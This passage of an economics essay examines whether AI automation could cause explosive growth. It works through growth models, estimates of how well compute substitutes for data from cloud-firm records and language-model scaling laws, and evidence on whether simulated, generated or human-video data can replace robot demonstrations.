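Population history offers a test of the rule. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that labour used to be reproducible, because more output fed more people, who then had more ideas. The world economy's annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, output per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year.

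The condition fits this history. Trammell and Korinek put capital's share at 33 per cent and cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies an r of about one third. Without labour, these sum to about 0.67, which is too low for an explosion. When labour was also reproducible, land was the only input that was not. The turn can therefore be explained without a change in the elasticity, but the evidence is loose, because the early figures are uncertain and the curve that fits them best has world output reaching infinity by 2047.

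### How four growth models use the condition

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the task model, with an elasticity below 1 between tasks. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Complementarity does not stop growth in their model, because the set of tasks that need people can keep shrinking. As Trammell and Korinek restate the result, each wave of automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer remaining tasks. If a constant fraction m of those tasks passes to machines each year, and machines are plentiful, output growth approaches

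m/(1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 4 per cent a year. Growth stays exponential with complements as long as automation continues at that rate.

Aghion and colleagues also consider machines replacing people in research. Even if σ is 1 in both production and research, growth becomes hyperbolic when the exponents on capital are large enough. But their appendix includes a case in which automating part of the research process slows growth. Faster imitation at one stage of innovation shortens the period of monopoly profits from another, so firms invest less. The condition above leaves out such incentives, so meeting it shows only that acceleration is technically possible.

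Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, puts much more weight on the elasticity. In an earlier draft (Nordhaus 2017), he calls substitutability between information and conventional inputs the key question for a singularity, his term for a sharp and continuing acceleration in growth. A typical simulation has constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes information capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

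The floor formula may explain why the acceleration is slow to arrive. At σ = 1.25 the exponent on a is 5, so a capital weight of one third reduces the floor to 1/243 of A. If productivity grows by 10 per cent a year, offsetting that reduction takes 58 years.

Nordhaus then checked whether the data show the early signs such a path should produce. According to the commentary *Failed Singularity Model*, four of his six predictions have the wrong sign, the other two imply that growth won't reach 20 per cent for at least a century, and his best estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is below 1. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the data to 2025 does not change the conclusions.

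The tests are good evidence that the accumulation of information capital is not already accelerating growth. They are weaker evidence against an acceleration that starts with automated research. Trammell and Korinek note that theories of this kind predict little advance warning in economic data. Estimates of how well machines replace people also contain no data on tasks that machines cannot yet do, so they don't show how substitutable people will be in those tasks once machines can do them.

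Trammell and Korinek themselves combine all the cases in one framework. They show that if machines become gross substitutes for labour in production and also take over research, growth is hyperbolic for any positive return to research. If machines take over research alone, labour still limits production and the reproducible share is close to 0, so an explosion requires r to be above 1. Estimates of r differ a great deal:

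| Where r applies | Estimated r | Reproducible share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | above 67% |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in average researcher ability | about 3/5 | above 40% |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | any |
| AI software | above 1 | any |

The values for semiconductors and software would make research automation explosive on its own. But both are based on the assumption that all of an industry's progress comes from its own researchers, and Trammell and Korinek warn that either could be too high if ideas from other industries contributed. They also suggest that progress may need information that only real economic activity generates. If that information is a gross complement to research effort, a large population of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

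Trammell and Korinek treat land and other natural resources as the input that cannot be reproduced. If resources are a gross complement to everything else, they must eventually hold output back, but Trammell and Korinek argue that growth could accelerate for a long time first. With an r of one third, acceleration continues until resources' share of costs exceeds one third, and today it is below 5 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent, the formula for cost shares implies that the other inputs would have to grow 1.8-fold relative to resources to reach one third if σ = 0.2, 9.5-fold if σ = 0.5, and about 8,000-fold if σ = 0.8. So for a forecast of the next few decades, the present cost share of the scarce input can matter as much as whether σ is below 1.

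If σ for resources is exactly 1 and technology improves at a steady exogenous rate, growth settles at the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. With a 5 per cent resource share, technical progress of 1 per cent a year supports growth of 20 per cent a year, which would transform the economy but is still exponential. When capital is the only reproducible input and its share is 33 per cent, the same progress supports growth of 1.5 per cent.

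*Explosive growth from AI automation* derives the same threshold as Trammell and Korinek in different notation. Its condition for hyperbolic growth is that the returns to research plus the exponent on capital exceed 1, and it calculates that a capital exponent of 0.68 is enough. It predicts an exponent close to 1 if AI can do all human work, because capital would then be the only input.

A further argument in the paper needs no technical progress at all. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of equipment and workers, and investment can buy both, since AI systems count as workers. The reproducible share is then 1 and r is 0, which puts the economy exactly on the boundary, with constant exponential growth. The paper calculates that the rate exceeds 30 per cent a year, and so counts as explosive by its own definition, if

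cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

It estimates the cost at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a rough figure for the human brain's computation. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent would be enough. The estimate excludes robots, which the paper prices at around $100,000 each for work such as spot welding. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would rise to 83 per cent, which no economy could sustain. At $20,000 a robot, it would be 36 per cent, close to rates some East Asian countries have reached.

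The paper predicts that robot prices will fall as production expands, and many AI workers would need no body. But its Cobb-Douglas function has no separate input for real-world data, and it assumes AI workers already have every skill they need. If robots have to learn from recordings that investment cannot quickly produce, the reproducible share is below 1, and whether it rises or falls depends on how well compute and machines can substitute for those recordings.

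## Can more compute make up for missing data?

Evidence on how well compute replaces data comes from businesses that change their mix of rented storage and processing when prices change, and from experiments that train language models on different amounts of text. Both sources put σ below 1, although they measure different things and neither involves robots.

### Estimating σ from firms' choices

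For a firm that minimises its costs, taking logs of the CES formula for relative prices gives an equation that economists can estimate:

log(C/D) = constant + σ × log(price of data ÷ price of compute) + σ × log(compute productivity)

Estimating the equation requires no figures for output, labour or equipment, but its last term is a problem because economists cannot observe how much a firm gets out of an hour of computing, and this productivity may move together with prices. If many firms find new uses for compute at once, their demand pushes up its price. C/D then rises as compute becomes more expensive, and a simple regression underestimates σ. A single firm with heavy computing needs may instead search for the cheapest data centre, which makes the regression overestimate σ. The usual remedy is an instrument, meaning something that shifts the prices a firm faces but has no other connection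 to its demand.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues apply this method to a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021. They measure data in gigabytes stored and compute in core-hours, so eight processor cores running for five hours count as 40 core-hours. Their instrument combines the list prices at each data centre with the locations a firm was using ten months earlier. Few firms are large enough to influence list prices. Moving large datasets is slow and costly, so a firm's old locations still affect what it pays.

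| Industry | σ, simple regression | σ, with instrument | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Services | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Manufacturing | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Using the instrument lowers every estimate of the elasticity of substitution between data and compute, as expected if firms with heavy computing needs look for cheaper computing. Demirer and colleagues conclude that data and compute are more complementary than traditional inputs. That seems too strong, because their estimates fall within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that they cite for capital and labour.

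Data accounts for 23 per cent of the firms' combined spending on data and computation. With that share and constant returns, the ceiling formula implies that unlimited computation with fixed data would double the combined output of the two inputs at σ = 0.32 and multiply it by 3.2 at σ = 0.44.

### What happened when data became more expensive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, made personal data more costly to hold but had little direct effect on the cost of computation. Demirer and colleagues compare EU firms with US firms that were in the same industry and had similar earlier cloud use, excluding multinationals. In the law's second year, EU firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computation than the US firms. Among firms that used both inputs, the ratio of data to computation fell by 13 per cent.

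They calculate from their estimates of σ that the law had the same effect as a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data, ranging from 15 per cent in manufacturing to 28 per cent in software. Because data is the smaller part of spending, the combined cost of data and computation rose by only 3.9 per cent. Total production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, or about €18 billion a year across the industries covered. They also find that σ fell in software and services after the law.

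The drop in computation suggests that the inputs are complements, but it doesn't prove that σ is below 1. When data becomes more expensive, a firm uses more computation for each gigabyte but also does less data processing overall. Computation falls whenever the second effect is larger, which can happen even at σ = 2.

The drop is also surprisingly large. If σ is 0.4 and data became 22 per cent more expensive, declines of 26 and 15 per cent would mean that firms cut data processing by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its cost. The same paper treats data processing as a complement to labour and capital, which implies a much weaker response, so the law probably reduced cloud use in other ways too. This doesn't undermine the estimates of σ, which are based on how the ratio of the inputs changes with cloud prices.

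Gigabytes are a poor measure of training data. Demirer and colleagues could not see what the firms stored or how they used it. A newspaper's photo archive counts as data, and an hour of video from an empty warehouse can take up more space than a thousand labelled attempts to pick up a box. The price covers storing data but not collecting it, and collecting robot recordings requires a robot and often a human operator. The 23 per cent cost share is therefore a poor guide to robotics.

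The core-hours include logistics, accounting and websites as well as any AI training. The estimates also describe how firms adjust from month to month using their existing methods. A developer with years to find a training method that needs less data might be able to substitute more compute for data.

### The elasticity inside a scaling law

Training experiments measure substitution without any prices. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts the error. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used it to plan a language model called Chinchilla:

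L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, so L − E is the reducible loss.

The elasticity depends only on which combinations of N and D give the same result, so we can measure the result on any scale we like. If α and β are equal, raising the reducible loss to the power −1/α gives

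capability = (L − E)^(−1/α) = [A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−α)]^(−1/α)

This is a CES function with ρ = −α. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), it follows that

σ = 1/(1 + α)

When α is 0.35, σ is 0.74. If α and β differ, σ depends slightly on the mix of inputs. At the mix that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, the formula holds if α is replaced with the average of α and β.

Suppose limited model size and limited data contribute equally to the reducible loss. An infinitely large model would remove the first contribution and halve the loss. Increasing both model size and data by a factor of k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.35), which halves it when k is 2^(1/0.35), or about 7.2. So an infinitely large model trained on the same text would do only as well as a model about 7 times larger trained on about 7 times as much text.

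Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the more than 400 original training runs, which they reconstructed from a published chart. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely. The correction lowered the recommended amount of text from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20 but hardly changed σ.

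Both fits are now mainly of historical interest. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fit the law to two newer sets of runs, Farseer and one of their own at Meta. They find that the formula is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. These cases matter most here because they show what happens when one input has to make up for the other. To fix this, they raise the sum of the two terms to a power, k, so that the benefit of a larger model can depend on how much data it has. This power changes only the scale of the output, so the formula for σ stays the same, but the fitted values of α and β change.

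| Training runs | Formula | α | β | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | sum of two terms | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.76 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | sum of two terms | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.74 |
| Farseer | sum of two terms | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Farseer | with power k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Meta | sum of two terms | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Meta | with power k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

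For the Meta runs, σ falls from 0.75 to 0.60 when the formula includes the power k. At 0.60, making the model infinitely large helps only as much as increasing both inputs 2.8-fold, compared with about 7-fold at 0.75. The formula with k predicts those runs better, so the lower value deserves more weight there.

### From model size to compute

These values describe substitution between model size and data, but a larger model is only one use of compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, because the run uses every parameter for every token. If compute is fixed, training on more text requires a smaller model.

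When a fixed amount of compute is split optimally between model size and training data, an extra token doesn't lower the loss, because using a smaller model exactly offsets the gain from training on it. The elasticity of substitution between compute and data is 0 at that point and rises as data becomes scarcer. With α and β both at 0.35, it reaches 0.49 when a 1 per cent increase in data lowers the loss twice as much as a 1 per cent increase in model size, and it approaches 0.74 when data is extremely scarce. It stays below 1, so compute and data are always complements.

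The next table starts from the best split, with the reducible loss set to 1. In the middle column all the extra compute goes into a larger model, and in the last column data grows as well.

| Compute | Reducible loss, data fixed | Reducible loss, data growing too |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.72 | 0.67 (data 3.2-fold) |
| 100-fold | 0.60 | 0.45 (data 10-fold) |
| 10,000-fold | 0.52 | 0.20 (data 100-fold) |
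| unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |

Missing data costs little during the first tenfold increase in compute. By 10,000-fold, nearly all the benefit of a larger model is used up.

### Reading the same text again

The table assumes that the model trains on each text once. Developers can also spend compute on repeated passes over the same text, called epochs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises an influential 2023 finding that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs, that repetition remained useful up to about 16, and that the gains ended at 40.

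Chai and Xiong (2026) measure this more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. They train models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. In runs that use up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens falls to half after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this takes about ten epochs.

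With 500 million tokens of text, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. For a single epoch, the fitted optimum is about 25 tokens per parameter, or a model of 20 million parameters. Compute can therefore usefully grow about 43-fold without new text. Beyond that point, a larger model or more epochs make predictions worse, because the model increasingly memorises its training text. In a CES function, by contrast, extra compute always adds at least a little output.

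### Better use of the same text

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, but a different recipe can move the limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ask how well a model could do with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

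The first change was much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and larger models then kept improving. The second was to train an ensemble of several models on the same text and average their predictions. The models start from different random values and see the text in a different order, so they may pick up different patterns.

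Kim and colleagues measure the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 2.09, and an ensemble of five reached 3.75. They estimate a limit of 5.17 by extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. This estimate comes from several layers of fitted curves, so the 3.75 figure is more reliable.

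The ensemble of five has 7 billion parameters, about 700 times as many as the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give for so little text. Developers would not need to run the whole ensemble after training, though. Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million parameters on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

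The gain looks much larger on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on all 73 billion with default settings. The reported gain in data efficiency is 17.5-fold. But smaller batches and repeated epochs alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, about half of the full increase to 40.6 per cent. The 73-billion-token model did not have these improvements.

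A fivefold gain in data efficiency raises the limit set by scarce data but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of 3 per cent a year for web text and 300 per cent a year for compute spent on pre-training, the main phase of language-model training. At that rate of compute growth, text would have to double every year to keep model size and data in balance. If text has just become scarce, the fivefold gain would cover the shortfall for about two and a half years.

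### Text written by models

Compute can also be used to generate training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also starts from 200 million real tokens and a model of 300 million parameters. Adding rephrased versions of the documents gave a data efficiency of 1.48. Stitching the rephrasings together into longer documents raised this to 1.64, and a method based on generated "latent thoughts" reached 1.80. The baseline already used a well-chosen number of epochs and weight decay, so these gains are in addition to part of the gain that Kim and colleagues found.

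*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) finds that training on generated text works better than simply repeating the existing data for the same number of training tokens. Generating the text took 27 per cent of total computing time for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 per cent for one with 1.1 billion. Such gains can overstate the effect of compute alone if the model that generates the text learned from a much larger collection, because some of the benefit then comes from that collection.

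*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests training models on synthetic sequences, which can be generated without limit, before training them on natural language. This helps when real text is scarce and the synthetic training uses additional compute. When both approaches get the same compute, training on natural language works as well or better, even if that means repeating the same 100 million tokens.

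| Method | Gain in data efficiency | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 (limit 2.29) | standard recipe |
| Ensemble of five | 3.75 (limit 5.17) | standard recipe |
| Rephrased text | 1.48 | one model with tuned weight decay |
| Stitched rephrasings | 1.64 | one model with tuned weight decay |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 | one model with tuned weight decay |

All these experiments used small models, and most used little text. They show that compute can replace a good deal of data, probably more than the single-pass scaling law suggests, but the measured gains are about 1.5-fold to 4-fold.

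### When compute can produce its own training signal

Rephrasing and ensembles get more out of text that already exists. Compute can go further where a program can check answers cheaply. A model writes many attempts at a proof or a piece of software, a proof checker or a set of tests marks each one, and developers train the model on the attempts that pass. The checker adds information that the original text did not contain, namely which of the new answers are correct. The number of new examples is

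verified examples = success rate × compute spent ÷ compute per attempt

where an attempt includes the check. If a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 100,000 attempts produce 1,000 correct solutions, and twice the compute produces twice as many. Training on them can raise the success rate, which makes the next thousand cheaper. In such a field, data is a reproducible input made from compute, and a fixed stock of human examples matters much less.

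If the model's success rate is zero, no amount of compute produces an example with this method, so the model must first learn enough from human work to succeed occasionally. The method also depends on the quality of the check, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

Physical tasks rarely meet these conditions. A computer can store all the rules of chess or arithmetic, but it has no exact value for the friction of a wet cardboard box. Suppose a robot learning to fold shirts also succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and each attempt takes a minute. One robot working non-stop would need about 69 days to make 100,000 attempts. Faster chips would not shorten that, although a second robot would halve it. Someone also has to unfold the shirts, repair the gripper and decide which folds are good enough.

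Some physical checks can be automated cheaply. For example, a scale under a bin can confirm that a robot has dropped a part into it. But every attempt still takes up a robot, so the supply of recordings of checked attempts depends on the number of robots as well as on compute. A simulator can run attempts without a robot, but the accuracy of its results depends on how well it models the physics.

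## Can simulation and video replace data collected by robots?

A simulator can run thousands of attempts at folding a shirt in parallel, without anyone having to reset the shirts between attempts. If a robot learned as much from these attempts as from real ones, compute could replace most real-world data. In experiments so far, simulated data has replaced a large part of the robot data that some tasks need, but each additional simulated attempt helps less, and in several experiments the gain nearly disappears.

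Most of these experiments use imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and movements as a demonstration. Developers then train a policy, a neural network that computes the robot's next movement from its sensor readings, to reproduce the demonstrations. They can also obtain demonstrations from simulators, world models or videos of people, none of which requires a robot for every attempt.

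### Simulation

The developer first builds a three-dimensional model of the robot and its surroundings. A planning program then performs the task in the model, or a person demonstrates it a few times and software generates more demonstrations from those. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one such program, MimicGen. It cuts each demonstration into pieces that each involve one object, shifts the pieces to fit new object positions, runs the result in the simulator and keeps the attempts that succeed. MimicGen produced more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks from about 200 human ones.

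Simulated scenes look different from real ones, and simulated objects move differently. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied how each difference affects a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. Their simulator used simplified physics without momentum. They used a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real world so that they could control the differences exactly.

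Giving both simulators the same physics improved the success rate by 15.5 per cent. The rate fell slightly when they were made to look the same, because the policy could no longer distinguish the simulators, which still required different movements. Adding a label that identified the simulator made up for the loss. For this task, accurate physics was therefore more useful than perfect images.

AI can now do much of the work of building simulations. In *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reconstructs a scene from a photograph and writes a program that performs the task. The simulator runs the program with the objects in different positions and records the exact movements. A video model then turns the crude simulated images into realistic ones. Policies trained on this data did better than those trained on the raw simulation, and came close to those trained on an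 equal number of real demonstrations.

The system needs less new robot data partly because it makes better use of old robot data, so the saving does not come from compute alone. Its video model was trained on 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos, which the agent built from four existing collections of robot recordings.

### World models

A world model is a neural network that generates plausible experience, usually as video, without explicit equations for friction or gravity. NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025) is a well-known example, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes its steps. Developers adapt a general video generator to their robot, then use it to generate videos of the robot doing new tasks. Videos contain no motor commands, so another network, an inverse dynamics model, estimates which movement would lead from each frame to the next. The videos and estimated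 movements then serve as demonstrations. *DreamGen* generated 7,000 demonstrations with each video model it compared.

Mistakes can enter both in generating the video and in estimating the robot's movements from it. *RoboDream* (2026) warns that generating the robot together with its surroundings can change the robot's shape or make it move in ways its joints do not allow. Even a convincing video is poor training data if the estimated movements would not reproduce what it shows.

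*Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) tests whether it helps to check generated trajectories by replaying them. When all the trajectories had passed this check, one type of policy succeeded in 43 per cent of trials, averaged over seven tasks. With 80 per cent checked it succeeded in 33 per cent, and with half checked in 21 per cent. On two drawer tasks, adding generated trajectories beyond about 150 helped only slightly. In *V-Dreamer* (2026), which uses generated video to build simulated demonstrations, the success rate rose from 26 per cent with 1,000 trajectories to a peak of 37 per cent with 2,500.

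### Human video

People already record enormous amounts of video of hands doing useful work. To train robots on it, developers track the hand and the objects, translate the hand's path into gripper movements, and combine the result with robot demonstrations. But a gripper has fewer fingers than a hand and applies force differently, and ordinary video does not record force. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier methods transfer geometry, progress and visual goals but do not address how an action changes the objects.

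The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that human video helps only after a policy has trained on sufficiently varied robot data. After that, the video nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. If this developer's result holds more widely, robot data raises the value of human video, although that alone does not put the elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1.

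People can also collect data by wearing a gripper. Generalist AI uses wearable pincers that record small movements and images while people do manual work, according to the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. In *GEN-1*, the company says it has collected half a million hours of real-world data, and that each result it presents then needed only about one hour of robot data. It also says the model does not solve all tasks.

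Half a million hours is about 250 years of full-time work. These recordings reduce the need for robots to collect data, but they still have to be made in the real world, and more compute does not produce them. An earlier announcement, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, claims that errors in predicting the next movement fall predictably as the amount of this kind of data grows. Prediction error is easier to measure than success at a task, but one can improve without the other.

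### How many simulated episodes equal one real one?

Researchers can measure how well simulated demonstrations replace real ones by training policies on different mixtures of the two. The rate of exchange is the number of simulated demonstrations that improve a policy as much as one more real demonstration.

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested mixtures of simulated and real data on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) compared real demonstrations with simulated ones generated from a scan of the workplace, without mixing them.

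| Task | Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Success, real data only | Success, with simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target (Wei and colleagues) | 10 | up to 2,000 | 10% | 70% |
| Push a block to a target (Wei and colleagues) | 50 | up to 2,000 | 50% | 95% |
| Move objects from counter to sink (Maddukuri and colleagues) | 50 | 10,000 | 44% | 67% |
| Move a cup (Maddukuri and colleagues) | 20 | 1,000 | 65% | 95% |
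| Put a block in a bowl (Sato and colleagues) | 100 | 1,000 | 87% | 93% (simulated only) |
| Put two fruits on a plate (Sato and colleagues) | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 87% (simulated only) |

In the block-pushing task, policies trained only on real data succeeded 50 per cent of the time with 50 demonstrations and 100 per cent with 150, so a 70 per cent success rate corresponds to roughly 80 or 90 real demonstrations. The policy in the first row had only 10, so the simulated data replaced 70 to 80. The same calculation for the second row gives 85 to 90. If both results used all 2,000 simulated demonstrations, it took about 25 simulated demonstrations, on average, to replace one real one. With only 20 trials per policy, the true ratio could easily be half or double that.

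The rate worsens quickly as simulated data is added, which the average does not show. On the counter-to-sink task, the first 500 simulated demonstrations raised success by 9 percentage points and the next 9,500 by 14, so each later demonstration added about a twelfth as much on average.

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation. They compared a policy's movements on the real robot with the most similar movements in its training data. Most of the matches were real demonstrations, although the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated data mainly helped in positions that the real data did not cover. Once those gaps are filled, more simulated data adds little.

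Maddukuri and colleagues found the same kind of benefit when they tested a humanoid on unfamiliar objects. Success rose from 10 to 80 per cent with simulated data that included a wider range of objects. Across their six tasks, the best mixture raised average success from 45 to 83 per cent. Much of this gain came from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Without that task, the average gain is 27 percentage points instead of 38.

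Developers also choose how often training draws on each kind of data. In the cup task, success was highest, at 95 per cent, when training drew simulated examples 99 per cent of the time. At higher shares it fell to 60 per cent, below the 65 per cent achieved with real data alone. A badly chosen share can therefore hide the benefit of simulated data.

Adding real data to simulated data does not always improve a robot's performance. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real demonstrations per task plus either 400 or 800 simulated ones. Doubling the simulated data raised successes from 28 to 32 out of 60 across three tasks. On one of the tasks, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone, possibly because the real and simulated images still differed too much.

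Whether simulation is worthwhile depends on both the rate of exchange and the relative cost. Sato and colleagues calculate that a simulated demonstration is worth less than a teleoperated one but costs about a tenth as much to make. Their figures imply that an operator needs about 55 minutes to collect 100 demonstrations of the block task, while their system needs about 90 minutes to generate 1,000. The system saves labour, because a person is needed only for the scan and set-up, but it takes longer overall. The results also depend on the policy. The table shows the stronger of two policies. The weaker one scored only 7 per cent on the fruit task with simulated data, against 27 per cent with real data.

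### The bias floor

A simulator's errors do not average out. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021), which tests image recognition instead of robots, expresses this with a formula for the error after training on S synthetic examples:

error = floor + A·S^(−α)

The second term shrinks towards zero as S grows. The floor, which the paper calls the transfer gap, remains.

A simple example shows where the floor comes from and how real data lowers it. Suppose a robot has to learn how far a box slides when pushed. Real pushes scatter around the true distance with variance v, so the average of R real pushes has an expected squared error of v/R. Simulated pushes scatter equally widely, but around a distance that is wrong by b because the simulator's friction is slightly off. The average of S simulated pushes has an expected squared error of

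b² + v/S

Unlimited simulation removes v/S and leaves b². If the developer combines the two averages with the best possible weights, the error becomes

error = v/[R + S·N/(S + N)], with N = v/b²

S simulated pushes are therefore worth S·N/(S + N) real ones. As S grows without limit, their worth approaches N and the error approaches its floor:

lowest error = v/(R + N)

In this example, unlimited simulated data has the same effect as N real demonstrations. Simulated data replaced between 70 and 90 real demonstrations in the block-pushing experiments, so the next table assumes N = 80 and 50 real demonstrations. The formula then gives the elasticity of substitution between simulated and real demonstrations.

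| Simulated episodes | Worth in real episodes | Simulated episodes needed to match one more real one | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 40 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 69 | 53 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 77 | 676 | 0.55 |
| unlimited | 80 | no limit | 0.5 |

The two kinds of data start as good substitutes and become complements at about 170 simulated episodes. If each simulated episode takes the same amount of computing, the elasticity between simulated and real data is also the elasticity between compute and real data. Nesting A assumed that this elasticity was 2 at every mix, which fits only the early part of this table. A developer who measured σ in a small experiment might find a value well above 1 and wrongly conclude that a thousandfold increase in compute could make up for missing robot data.

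Halving the bias quadruples N, so making a simulator more accurate can help far more than running it more times. Compute can improve accuracy by allowing finer calculations of how objects bend and touch, but someone still has to measure the friction of a particular box.

### Walking and handling objects

The size of the bias helps explain why simulation has been more successful in locomotion than in manipulation. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single policy in simulation on about 1,000 robot bodies, including humanoids and four- and six-legged robots. The policy controlled real robots without training on any real-world data, even when the researchers restricted some of the robots' joints.

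The manufacturer of a walking robot knows its weight, dimensions and motor strength, and the robot mainly touches the ground with its feet. A robot that handles objects touches things whose weight, friction and stiffness are often unknown. A small error in the angle of a push can spin a block the wrong way, whereas a walking robot can often correct a small error in one step with the next.

Some manipulation tasks are easier to simulate than others. The exact friction matters less once a gripper holds a rigid block firmly, as in the *DREAM* experiments. When Sato and colleagues tested policies in their reconstructed workplace, the policies ranked in the same order as on the real robot, although simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Maddukuri and colleagues name liquids and deformable objects as hard to simulate, and leave precise insertion to future work. Forecasts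 that extend the success of simulated walking to cooking, laundry or assembly therefore assume that the bias will become similarly small in those tasks.

### A growth model with cheap and costly data

Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, put a similar trade-off into a growth model. It concerns generative AI in general and has no robots or physical capital. Firms use producer data, P, which people collect from real production, and AI-generated data, G, which is cheaper because existing AI-generated data helps to produce more of it. A CES function combines them into a dataset, D. The chance that a product fails completely depends on the ratio of the two:

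error rate = e₀ × exp[−ξ·(P/G)^τ]
output of a product = (1 − error rate) × D^η × labour

The baseline sets e₀ to 0.95, ξ to 1, τ to 0.5 and η to 0.06. The error rate is 35 per cent with equal amounts of AI-generated and producer data, and 86 per cent with 100 times as much AI-generated data as producer data.

The long-run outcome depends on which kind of data grows faster:

- When AI-generated data grows faster, the share of workers who collect producer data falls towards zero and the error rate approaches 95 per cent. Output still grows, because the remaining 5 per cent of products benefit from an ever larger dataset.
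- When producer data grows faster, the error rate approaches zero and AI-generated data becomes negligible.
- When both grow at the same rate, the error rate stays constant.

Growth remains bounded in all three regimes because output per head is proportional to population raised to a fixed power. That power is about 0.41 at the baseline values, so if population grows by 2 per cent a year, output per head grows by about 0.8 per cent. Chang and colleagues also find that competing firms use too little of both kinds of data, and they suggest limiting AI-generated data or requiring that it be combined with real data.

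The boundary between the regimes depends heavily on how much existing AI-generated data contributes to new data. Chang and colleagues set this parameter at 0.25 after asking ChatGPT how much existing data it uses when it writes something new, so the model cannot predict which regime will occur. Growth in the first regime also hides a large loss of output. If the error rate rises from 35 to 95 per cent, output falls to a thirteenth of its previous level, and with an exponent of 0.06, the dataset would have to grow about 4 × 10¹⁸-fold to make up for it.

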